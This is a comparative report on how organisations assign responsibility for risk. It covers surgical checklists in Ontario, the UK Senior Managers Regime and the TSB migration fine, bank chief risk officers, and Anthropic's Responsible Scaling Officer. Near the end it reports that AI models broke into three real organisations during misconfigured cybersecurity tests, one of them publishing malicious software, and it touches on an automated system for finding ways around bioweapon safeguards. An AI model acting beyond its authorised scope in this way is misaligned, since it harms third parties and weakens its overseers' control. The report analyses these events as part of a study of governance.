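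Weak implementation is more plausible. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, which many people found hard to believe. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* questions such reports and accompanies an account of an editorial about the study, written by Dr. Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. Ontario did not require formal team training, and hospitals introduced the checklist in different ways.

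Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77 percent for patients with a complete checklist, but not for the others. But a team has less time for a checklist when a patient is dying, so sicker patients may have been less likely to get a complete one. Urbach and colleagues accept that this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

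Ontario hospitals typically made a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, responsible for determining whether staff had completed the checklist for each operation. Because the province published completion rates, the coordinator tracked completion rather than complications. A hospital could report 100 percent completion even if its patients' outcomes had not improved. In the eight-hospital study, by contrast, someone worked full-time on finding out what happened to the patients.

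Local leadership could also explain the difference, but neither study tested this. All eight hospitals in Haynes and colleagues' study had a local leader, so there were none without one for comparison. Urbach and colleagues did not record who led adoption in Ontario, but they found that hospitals that adopted the checklist earlier, and might have been more enthusiastic, did not do better. An interviewee in *Study: Safety checklist reduces mortality* offers the sensible opinion that adoption "really needs to be clinician-led" and recommends a champion in the operating room.

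Some Canadian supporters of the checklist instead criticized the study's methods and conclusions, in a reply that Longwoods published, and said they feared the study would harm patients. One of them had helped introduce the checklist in every province, so he had experience of how hospitals used it but also a stake in its success.

The eight-hospital study may have overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no control group, and hospitals that improve by chance are more likely to publish. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six of 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three, when chance alone would produce about five significant changes. Any of the six could have published its own figures as a success. Urbach and colleagues note that other studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole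 hospital stay.

When they wrote, no randomized trial had shown that the checklist works, although they thought one was feasible. Such a trial could also test assigned responsibility by giving every hospital the same checklist and training but varying the coordinator's job. In half the hospitals, chosen at random, the coordinator would check only that staff had completed the checklist. In the other half, the coordinator would also review complications with the surgeons every month and be accountable for whether complications fell.

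## Banks: personal responsibility under the UK Senior Managers Regime and the chief risk officer

In the studies discussed so far, people who failed at an assigned goal answered mainly to their employer. A senior banker in Britain also answers to regulators, who can fine her personally if she neglects the part of the bank she is responsible for. Parliament created this system after the 2008 financial crisis, and the government is now trying to halve the burden it places on firms.

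### Why Britain introduced the regime

Two regulators supervise British banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for their financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for how they treat customers and behave in markets. Under the system that the Senior Managers Regime replaced, the PRA approved close to 14,800 people in advance for influential posts at banks and insurers. Critics said that so many decisions distracted regulators from the people who mattered most.

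Vetting people also did not establish who was responsible for what. In 2013, a parliamentary commission was concerned that senior bankers had escaped accountability for failures around the time of the crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) repeats the commission's warning that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere." Kalev and colleagues had made much the same argument about diversity.

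The new regime began in March 2016 for banks. It covered insurers fully from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019.

### How the regime assigns responsibility

The regime covers people who hold certain senior management functions, such as the chief executive, the head of finance, the chief risk officer and the chair of the board's audit committee. A regulator must approve each person. Some duties come with the function. For example, the head of finance always manages the firm's financial resources and reports on them to the board. Others are *prescribed responsibilities*, such as those for the firm's culture or its whistleblowing procedures. The firm can divide these among its senior managers but must assign all of them.

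Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities* that lists her duties. The firm combines this information in a *management responsibilities map*, which shows how the firm is run and who is responsible for each part. If something goes wrong, the regulator can look up whom to question.

Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and make it comply with the rules. They can delegate work, but must take reasonable steps when they do. When the PRA judges what was reasonable, it may consider the firm's size and complexity and whether the manager monitored the people she delegated to.

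The regime gives the goal to people who already run the business, so they usually have the authority to act on it, unlike a specialist such as the warehouse company's Ruiz, who had a goal but no power over the packing lines. However, the same person may have to meet a deadline and decide whether it is safe to meet it, a conflict that Weber's specialist avoids.

Supervisors use the assignments in their routine work. After important meetings, the PRA increasingly asks a firm to name the senior manager responsible for fixing a problem. Sam Woods, who heads the PRA, said in 2018 that the PRA would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each of its priorities, and what would happen if that manager failed. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70 percent of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

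### One responsibility, from assignment to fine

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it onto a version of Sabadell's platform by the end of 2017. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, to build and run the new system. Carlos Abarca, who became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015, had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company.

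When the regime began, Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the move. The Bank of England lists compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules among the prescribed responsibilities, and TSB split this responsibility between Abarca and another senior manager. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca, his share included the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the move would make its systems unstable. He therefore had to complete the move and guard against the harm it might do.

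TSB first scheduled the move for November 2017, then postponed it, partly at Abarca's urging. The new plan emphasized testing, but the project soon fell behind, and TSB departed from some of its testing plans to keep to the timetable. Each group of services that TSB moved early also had problems. Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

About two weeks before the main move, SABIS told TSB in a letter that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were still incomplete, and SABIS had relied on assurances from its own suppliers. Several of these suppliers had described what they expected to do rather than what they had done. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined the assurances critically. In a memorandum recommending that the move go ahead, he wrote a single paragraph stating that SABIS was ready and that TSB could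 rely on its letter. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

TSB moved its customers over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and all 550 branches had problems. TSB took more than six months to restore normal service to some customers and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* (2023).

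The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, and the PRA fined Abarca £116,600 in April 2023. He paid £81,620 because he agreed to settle early. The PRA's share of the bank's fine was £18.9 million, about 230 times what Abarca paid.

The PRA punished Abarca for checking too little, not for the breakdown. It found that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position, so a manager who had questioned SABIS thoroughly should have escaped a fine even if the systems had still failed. This is close to what Tetlock calls judging how someone reached a decision rather than how it turned out. However, the PRA investigated Abarca because of the breakdown. If the move had gone smoothly, probably nobody would have examined his decision to accept the letter.

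The case also shows that assigning responsibility may achieve little by itself. TSB had put Abarca's duties in writing more than two years before the move, and they covered both SABIS and the danger of instability. That made it easy to identify whom to question after the failure, but it did not make him press SABIS harder before the move. But one failure can't show how many other managers have delayed a risky project because of the regime.

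### What the firms told their regulator

In early 2020, the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. One part of the survey was for the senior manager who oversaw the regime at the firm, and the other was for the department that ran it.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has the regime changed behavior in the industry for the better? | Senior managers | 94% yes |
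| Has the regime changed behavior in the industry for the better? | Governance departments | 96% yes |
| Has it improved how you and your immediate colleagues work? | Senior managers | 83% yes |
| Has it made it easier to hold individuals to account, at least occasionally? | Governance departments | 94% yes |
| Has the industry become more averse to risk? | Governance departments | About half yes |

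Senior managers were thus more likely to report improvement in the industry than in their own work. Some may have worked carefully all along, as a few firms said, but people may also find it easier to repeat a favorable general opinion than to recall something they now do differently.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the respondents represented less than 10 percent of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. This is one of the survey's smaller problems, because 120 replies are enough to estimate a percentage reasonably well and most of the invited firms took part. The bigger problem is that the PRA asked people who ran the regime whether it worked, and they knew that the PRA supervised their firms. The PRA acknowledges this and advises caution.

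Independent evidence is limited. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. The board surveyed a wider set of employees over time and had no comparison group outside the regime, so the rise may have other causes.

The PRA also looked at pay. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events after which they reduced a responsible person's bonus or other variable pay. But rules on adjusting pay came before the regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had made the reductions larger or more frequent.

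None of this measures whether banks became safer. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how often banks and asset managers had serious failures between 2016 and 2019, when only the banks were in the regime. Insurers would be a worse comparison because they had a similar interim scheme. Banks were also adjusting to other post-crisis rules, which could explain part of any difference.

### How often regulators act

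The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, when 16 were still under way. Because investigations take years, the completed cases mostly concerned standards that predated the regime. Abarca was fined five years after the breakdown, and O'Connor still called the fine a relatively rare example of enforcement against an individual under the regime.

Milder sanctions were also uncommon. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, but in about four and a half years the PRA received only 16 such notifications about senior managers, who together held about 7,850 functions. The PRA had also never formally rejected an application to become a senior manager. That makes it look more lenient than it was, because firms can withdraw an application that is going badly, and they withdrew 98 in the year to September 2020.

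The low number of enforcement cases could mean that managers behave well or that they have little to fear. The PRA says it relies mainly on supervision rather than enforcement, and Dobbin and colleagues' results for federal contractors suggest that the prospect of a review can be enough to change behavior. But managers have to believe that a review is possible, and they may eventually stop believing it if the regulator rarely acts.

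### Objections to personal liability

One objection is that personal liability produces defensive paperwork. A manager who may have to prove years later that she acted reasonably has good reason to document every step and collect written assurances. Some firms told the PRA that they had become more cautious partly because they did not know how much documentation it expected.

The Abarca case partly answers this. Abarca had a written assurance, and the PRA fined him because he relied on it without testing it. Managers who understand the PRA's decision should ask harder questions, although some might just get a longer assurance. More caution is also not always harmful. The financial crisis had exposed the dangers of too little caution, and many of the surveyed firms thought the regime had improved decisions. However, the survey did not distinguish between banks that dropped reckless loans and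 banks that delayed sensible projects.

Scapegoating is a more serious concern. TSB's migration was a collective project. Sabadell wanted it before Abarca joined TSB, the board approved the revised plan, and executive and board committees oversaw the work. Naming one person could let the others treat the failure as his alone. The PRA says individual responsibility adds to the board's collective responsibility rather than replacing it, and most of the firms it surveyed agreed. It also fined the bank far more heavily than it fined Abarca.

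Whether a penalty is fair depends largely on what the person could have done. Abarca could have asked to see the suppliers' evidence and given the board SABIS's letter, so he was fined for things he could control. A clear map of responsibilities may also protect managers, because they can show that a failure was in someone else's area. But some firms told the PRA that certain prescribed responsibilities, such as capital funding and liquidity, did not naturally belong to any one person. Someone who takes on such a responsibility could have to answer for other people's decisions.

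Liability may also make good people reluctant to take the job. In the 2020 survey, 83 percent of firms said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill. A few had trouble recruiting heads of operations and chief risk officers, and a few said that fewer people were willing to become non-executive directors. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms said the regime deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans. Those firms also complained of slow approvals and strict rules on deferred pay, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem was due to liability. The PRA points out that managers must take reasonable steps but need not guarantee success, which may reassure candidates who know this.

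Firms may also respond by appointing people who resemble their predecessors, because they expect the regulator to approve them. Several people raised this possibility with the PRA, but the PRA had no data to test it.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) proposed changes intended to reduce the burden on business and help the economy grow. The FCA (2025) reported wide support for the regime and general agreement that it was meeting its aims, along with complaints about its cost.

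Many of the complaints concerned certification, which applies to people below senior manager whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Their employer must certify every year that each of them is fit for the job. Large firms told the government that this required thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality, which looks like ceremonial compliance. Firms also objected to having to revise statements of responsibilities for temporary changes, such as a manager covering for a colleague.

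The first changes took effect in April 2026. The FCA (2026) announced that firms would have more time to apply for approval after an unexpected vacancy and would need about 15 percent fewer certifications. The government promised to remove certification and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the law, so that regulators could write their own rules. The government and the regulators aim to halve the regime's burden.

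The regulators proposed larger changes in October 2026. According to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), they would abolish certification, remove nine prescribed responsibilities, and stop requiring firms to submit revised statements and maps, although firms would have to keep current versions themselves. Firms could also fill some posts, including chair of the board's risk committee, by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The FCA expects annual compliance costs of £434.5 million to fall by about 53 percent. According to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), applications for PRA approval would fall by about 43 percent. The consultations run until January 2027, and the regulators hope to publish final rules by the end of June.

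The FCA would also abolish the function that Abarca held, a category for senior people with overall responsibility for an area that no other function covers. The National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) reports that the regulators think firms have overused it. It says the change would apply only to firms that the PRA does not regulate, which would exclude TSB. But A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) discusses the effect on firms that both authorities regulate. Where the function disappears, other senior managers would have to take over its responsibilities, with more freedom to delegate them. If the manager who takes over is further from the work, she may find it harder to notice that a supplier is not ready.

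Under the proposals, managers a firm appoints by notification would still have the central duty to take reasonable steps and could still face penalties. The regulators acknowledge that a lighter regime may increase risk, according to the National Law Review. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that, without prior approval, firms could appoint some unsuitable people.

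Firms can count the hours they spend on the paperwork, but nobody has a good estimate of how much misconduct it prevents. The cuts to certification seem fairly safe, since several of the people who issue the certificates consider them a formality. It is harder to judge whether firms should stop submitting revised responsibilities maps to regulators. A map that only the firm reads may become outdated without anyone outside noticing, which makes decoupling between the map and actual practice more likely.

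### Chief risk officers

A chief risk officer is an executive who monitors a bank's risks, such as loans that borrowers may not repay. She is closer to Weber's specialist than Abarca was, because she usually has no sales or delivery target. Researchers have studied whether banks with strong risk officers did better in the financial crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk management at large American bank holding companies. The index took account of whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether she was a senior executive, whether she was among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the experience of the directors on the board's risk committee and how active the committee was.

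Companies with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses) during it. They also had fewer bad loans and better returns. A higher index was also followed by lower tail risk over a longer period that included calmer years. The index is more informative than whether the post exists, because it comes closer to measuring whether the officer has enough standing for others to listen to her. However, it cannot show which of its components matters. A bank that raised only its risk officer's pay would score higher, but there is no particular reason to expect it to become safer.

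In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks had higher stock returns and returns on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) during the crisis of 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. In most cases the higher returns were still negative.

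A plausible reason is that a risk officer who thinks the bank is lending too freely may be criticizing the chief executive's own strategy. If she reports only to him, he can decide what the directors hear, and he probably has a large say in her pay and promotion. TSB's directors made their decision without seeing SABIS's letter, which shows how much can depend on what one executive passes on. Reporting to the board makes the officer's objections harder to suppress, though it does not give her a veto.

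Cautious banks may also choose strong officers. Suppose a bank's directors became nervous about mortgages in 2005, bought fewer mortgage securities, and gave the risk officer a seat on the executive committee. Their bank would have come through the crisis better than most even if the officer had done nothing. As in the 2006 diversity study, comparing each bank with itself over time does not remove this problem. Measuring the index a year before the outcome doesn't remove it either, because the directors could have promoted the officer first and reduced the bank's risks afterwards.

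The bias could also lead the studies to understate what the risk officer contributes, because a bank that plans to expand into riskier business has more need of a strong one, just as a heavy polluter may have more reason to appoint a sustainability officer. Since both cautious banks and expanding ones could appoint a strong risk officer, the direction of the error is uncertain. Overstatement seems more likely for a reporting line, though, because a board that worries about risk can change it without spending anything.

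Returns during a crisis also measure only part of what a risk officer does. A bank that turns down risky loans may earn less for years before a crash, and its shareholders could end up no richer overall. Depositors and taxpayers bear some of the losses when a bank collapses but get little of the profit in good years, so the lower tail risk that Ellul and Yerramilli found is more relevant to them than returns are.

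## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to people who were also helping to build the product. Both known RSOs were co-founders with a second senior job, one as chief technology officer and the other as chief science officer. A bank's chief risk officer, who holds a comparable post, usually has no sales target. The RSOs had more standing in their company than most of the diversity managers and infection-control nurses in the earlier studies, but also a larger stake in the work they might have to stop.

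The officer implements Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging the training of its successors.

### Nine versions of the policy

Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, lists the appointment of an officer among that version's procedural commitments. Anthropic also defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Its central commitment was to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

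The company has since revised the policy eight times. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Anthropic's web page on developments in the policy (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors.

| Version | Effective | Main change for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic commits to appointing an officer |
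| 2.0 | October 2024 | The officer gets more duties; internal critics and outside experts comment on assessments |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The officer has new capability thresholds to apply |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers certain malicious insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the pause commitment and adds regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies the threshold for automated AI research and its own freedom to pause |
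| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic revises the automated research threshold again and may show fully unredacted Risk Reports to fewer staff |

Anthropic lists no change to the officer's duties after version 2.0, but version 3.0 was a complete rewrite and Anthropic did not itemize its changes. Most revisions changed the rules the officer applies or gave other people more opportunity to check the result.

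According to the website AI Productivity, Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, held the role until the October 2024 revision of the policy, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over. It is less clear who holds the role now. In a November 2026 post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he led much of Anthropic's safety work and that the company would soon report where it stood against the policy. That sounds like the officer's work, but he did not use the title. Version 3.4 of the policy describes the role without naming anyone, whereas a British bank must tell its regulator which senior manager holds each responsibility.

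### What the officer can decide

Version 3.4 lists six duties for the officer. Two let the officer make decisions, one lets the officer make proposals, and the other three involve overseeing work or receiving reports.

| Duty | Type | Limits in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on risk assessments | Decision | The chief executive shares the final decision on Risk Reports |
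| Make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies | Decision | None stated |
| Propose updates to the policy | Proposal | The chief executive also proposes them; the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust |
| Review major contracts for consistency with the policy | Oversight | No stated power to block a contract |
| Oversee implementation, including whether it has enough resources | Oversight | No stated control over a budget |
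| Receive and address reports of possible noncompliance | Receiving reports | Staff can choose another recipient |

The power to approve makes the officer a decision owner, unlike Ruiz at the warehouse company. The power to interpret the policy is easier to overlook but may matter as much, because many of the policy's key terms are open to argument. For example, Anthropic must analyze a new public model's risks separately if the model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, and someone has to decide what counts as significant.

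The oversight duties are weaker as written. An officer who finds a safety team understaffed may still have to persuade whoever controls the budget. A co-founder can probably manage that, but a less senior successor might not. The policy requires only "a designated member of staff," who need not be an executive, work full-time in the post, or be independent of the teams that build models. It also has no rule on who appoints or can dismiss the officer.

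### From a risk assessment to a decision

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Its own experts test the models, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain in a draft report whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts it trusts for comments too.

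The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for the model can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. If the officer's approval is necessary, either of them can block the plans, but if the chief executive's view prevails, the officer is closer to an adviser.

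The two don't have to send the report to the Board and the Trust until they have approved it. They must then include their decision and the internal feedback. The directors could presumably still intervene, since they run the company, but they would have to reverse a decision already made.

The Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision. Marginal risk is Anthropic's term for the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. An extra check is sensible here, because a company under competitive pressure will always find that argument attractive. However, the officer interprets the policy, including what counts as "a major role", and can therefore influence whether a decision needs anyone else's approval.

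Releases between Risk Reports go through a less formal process. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the officer must approve the release if it is a "relevant" decision. But the steps for collecting feedback and notifying the Board and the Trust apply specifically to Risk Reports. The process for informing directors about a major launch in the month after a report could therefore be less definite than the process for a routine report in which little had changed.

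### When an employee reports a violation

Risk Reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An engineer who learns that the latest report left one out can raise this anonymously or under her own name, with the officer or another designated recipient. At least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the officer.

Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms, keep a record, and protect her from retaliation. The Board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. If her report proves correct and the omission created a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the Board and may tell the public. The Trust has no set role at this stage, although its appointees sit on the Board. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave employees a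 way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which could help people who are unsure what the policy requires.

The officer probably approved the report that the complaint is about. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a Board member. Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule for a complaint about the chief executive, who approved the same report. The officer may also reply that the research was not "large-scale." Version 3.4 lets the officer judge what that term means and contains no procedure for appealing that judgment.

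Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising concerns publicly. At least 200 employees see each final Risk Report without redactions, so the engineer is unlikely to be the only person who could notice the omission.

### Why give so much to one senior insider?

Anthropic cannot yet define the dangers precisely, so someone has to decide how general rules apply to a particular model. The company writes that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A low test score may mean that a model is safe or that the testers failed to draw out what it can do. An officer who knows the research well is more likely to be able to tell which is true.

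Seniority also gives the post authority, which ServiCo's pay committee had and many university diversity officers lacked. A chief science officer who wants to postpone a training run or move researchers to a safety project probably doesn't have to ask many people. A co-founder is harder to fire for objecting. Someone who applies the rules every month will learn which ones waste time and can propose better ones.

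An officer who finds that a planned release conflicts with the policy can stop the release, interpret the policy so that the release complies, or propose a change to the policy. Anyone whose other job is to produce better models has a reason to prefer the last two options. Carlos Abarca faced a similar conflict at TSB and accepted an assurance that fitted the timetable.

The officer may also have a large financial stake in Anthropic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story about Anthropic's planned stock market listing, gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a delay made Anthropic lose its lead, a co-founder could lose a lot of money. Any employee with shares has some of the same incentive to avoid delay, so appointing a less senior officer would not remove the problem.

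The arrangement's strength therefore depends a good deal on the Board and the Trust. Directors appointed by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. The Board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. But the filing gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the officer's fellow founders have considerable power over the body meant to check them.

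Outside reviewers are a more independent audience, and Anthropic's rules for formal external review meet some of Tetlock's conditions for accountability that makes people more self-critical. Reviewers must know the field well and have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. But they normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, when both have a decision to defend. Anthropic says it will try to complete these reviews before the Board and the Trust consider a report. The reviews would need to happen even earlier to influence the officer's own judgment.

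There seems to be a strong case for giving an expert insider the authority to stop a release, but a weaker one for also letting that person settle disputes about what the policy means. The Board's safety committee could settle those disputes and leave technical decisions to the officer.

### Four lapses and the changes that followed

When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it reviewed the policy's first year and disclosed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without first updating the policy, as one reading of the policy required. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it try several times. And the tests in one area were not designed to show that a model would remain safe even if the company scaled it up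 sixfold, which was the required safety margin.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the missing test techniques, but in the other three cases it changed the policy. It set the testing interval at six months, clarified the ambiguous wording about placeholder tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement to estimate how further development would affect a model.

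A company can end decoupling by changing either its practice or its policy, and Anthropic mostly changed its policy. This may have been reasonable, since the company found that the three-month schedule made teams rush their tests at the expense of better methods, and nobody knew how to measure the sixfold margin with confidence. Anthropic also disclosed a delay of only three days, which suggests that someone was taking the details seriously. But the lapses were minor and harmless, so they are weak evidence of how the company would respond to a serious one.

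Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to commission a third party, about once a year, to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," much as the Ontario coordinators recorded whether surgical teams had completed a checklist. The reviewer could confirm that the officer had signed a Risk Report, but not that signing it was the right decision. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the results, and the company's page on the policy, last updated in May 2026, does not mention such a review.

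That page also never mentions the officer. It covers nearly three years of revisions, lapses and decisions about particular models, all attributed to "we". In February 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. The officer's job is to approve such decisions, so the officer was presumably involved. But the page doesn't show whether the officer ever disagreed with colleagues, asked for more tests, or delayed a release.

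### The end of the pause commitment

Two weeks after that announcement, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 kept the officer but dropped the promise to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all AI developers together. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Kaplan told Time, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." He had become the officer in 2024, so the person appointed to implement the commitment may have been the one publicly explaining why Anthropic dropped it.

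Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He credits the company for announcing the change before it had to choose between the promise and a model. He also reports the view of Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that public goals work better.

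Anthropic is right that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. But a commitment to pause is useful mainly when competitors are moving ahead, since that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic acknowledged that it gave up the rule before the situation it feared had arisen, so it never found out whether it would have kept the rule under pressure, or whether the officer would have insisted.

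Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

The change made the officer's job harder. Under the old policy, an officer who wanted to stop a model could point to the company's promise, but now the officer usually has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits. The studies of diversity programs and infection control suggest that rules work better when someone is responsible for them. Anthropic kept the responsible person but removed the firmest rule, which leaves the officer with less to enforce.

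The new policy does give the officer some concrete goals to oversee. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one that the company set in February 2026 and completed in October, almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outsiders who compete for rewards. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, but a published target with a date is easier to check than most safety goals.

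### Break-ins during tests and a gap in the safeguards

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one of the models, Mythos 5, had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused some riskier forms of training for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

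According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Amodei responded to the list with examples of choices that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for its principles, but they don't show whether its account to Congress was accurate.

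The break-ins may not have violated the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities but has no specific rule about isolating a test from the internet. It is therefore unclear whether an officer responsible for implementing the policy is also responsible for a badly isolated test, even though Anthropic runs the test because of the policy. The pauses that followed are the kind of decision the officer should approve, but the policy does not require Anthropic to disclose who made them.

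The company's second Risk Report, published in August, disclosed a failure closer to the officer's duties. Anthropic had promised to maintain its classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. According to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), there was an eleven-month classifier gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk. It also raised its risk estimate for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low."

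Overseeing implementation is one of the officer's six duties, and eleven months is a long time to miss a gap in one of the main safeguards. New cases would have alerted an infection-control nurse, but a filter can fail without causing visible harm, so someone has to check for failures. Still, the public knows about the gap because the policy requires Anthropic to report changes and deviations in its safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least as bad. He had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

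### A threshold that Anthropic revised and then met

The policy's threshold for automated research shows how the officer's powers of approval, interpretation and revision overlap. A model that could do AI research might speed up the development of still more capable models, leaving less time to make them safe. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly one of the causes.

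Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, for a ninefold gain. A developer moving at double speed would therefore achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. This is much harder to reach than a doubling of each researcher's output, because progress does not speed up in proportion to the amount of research.

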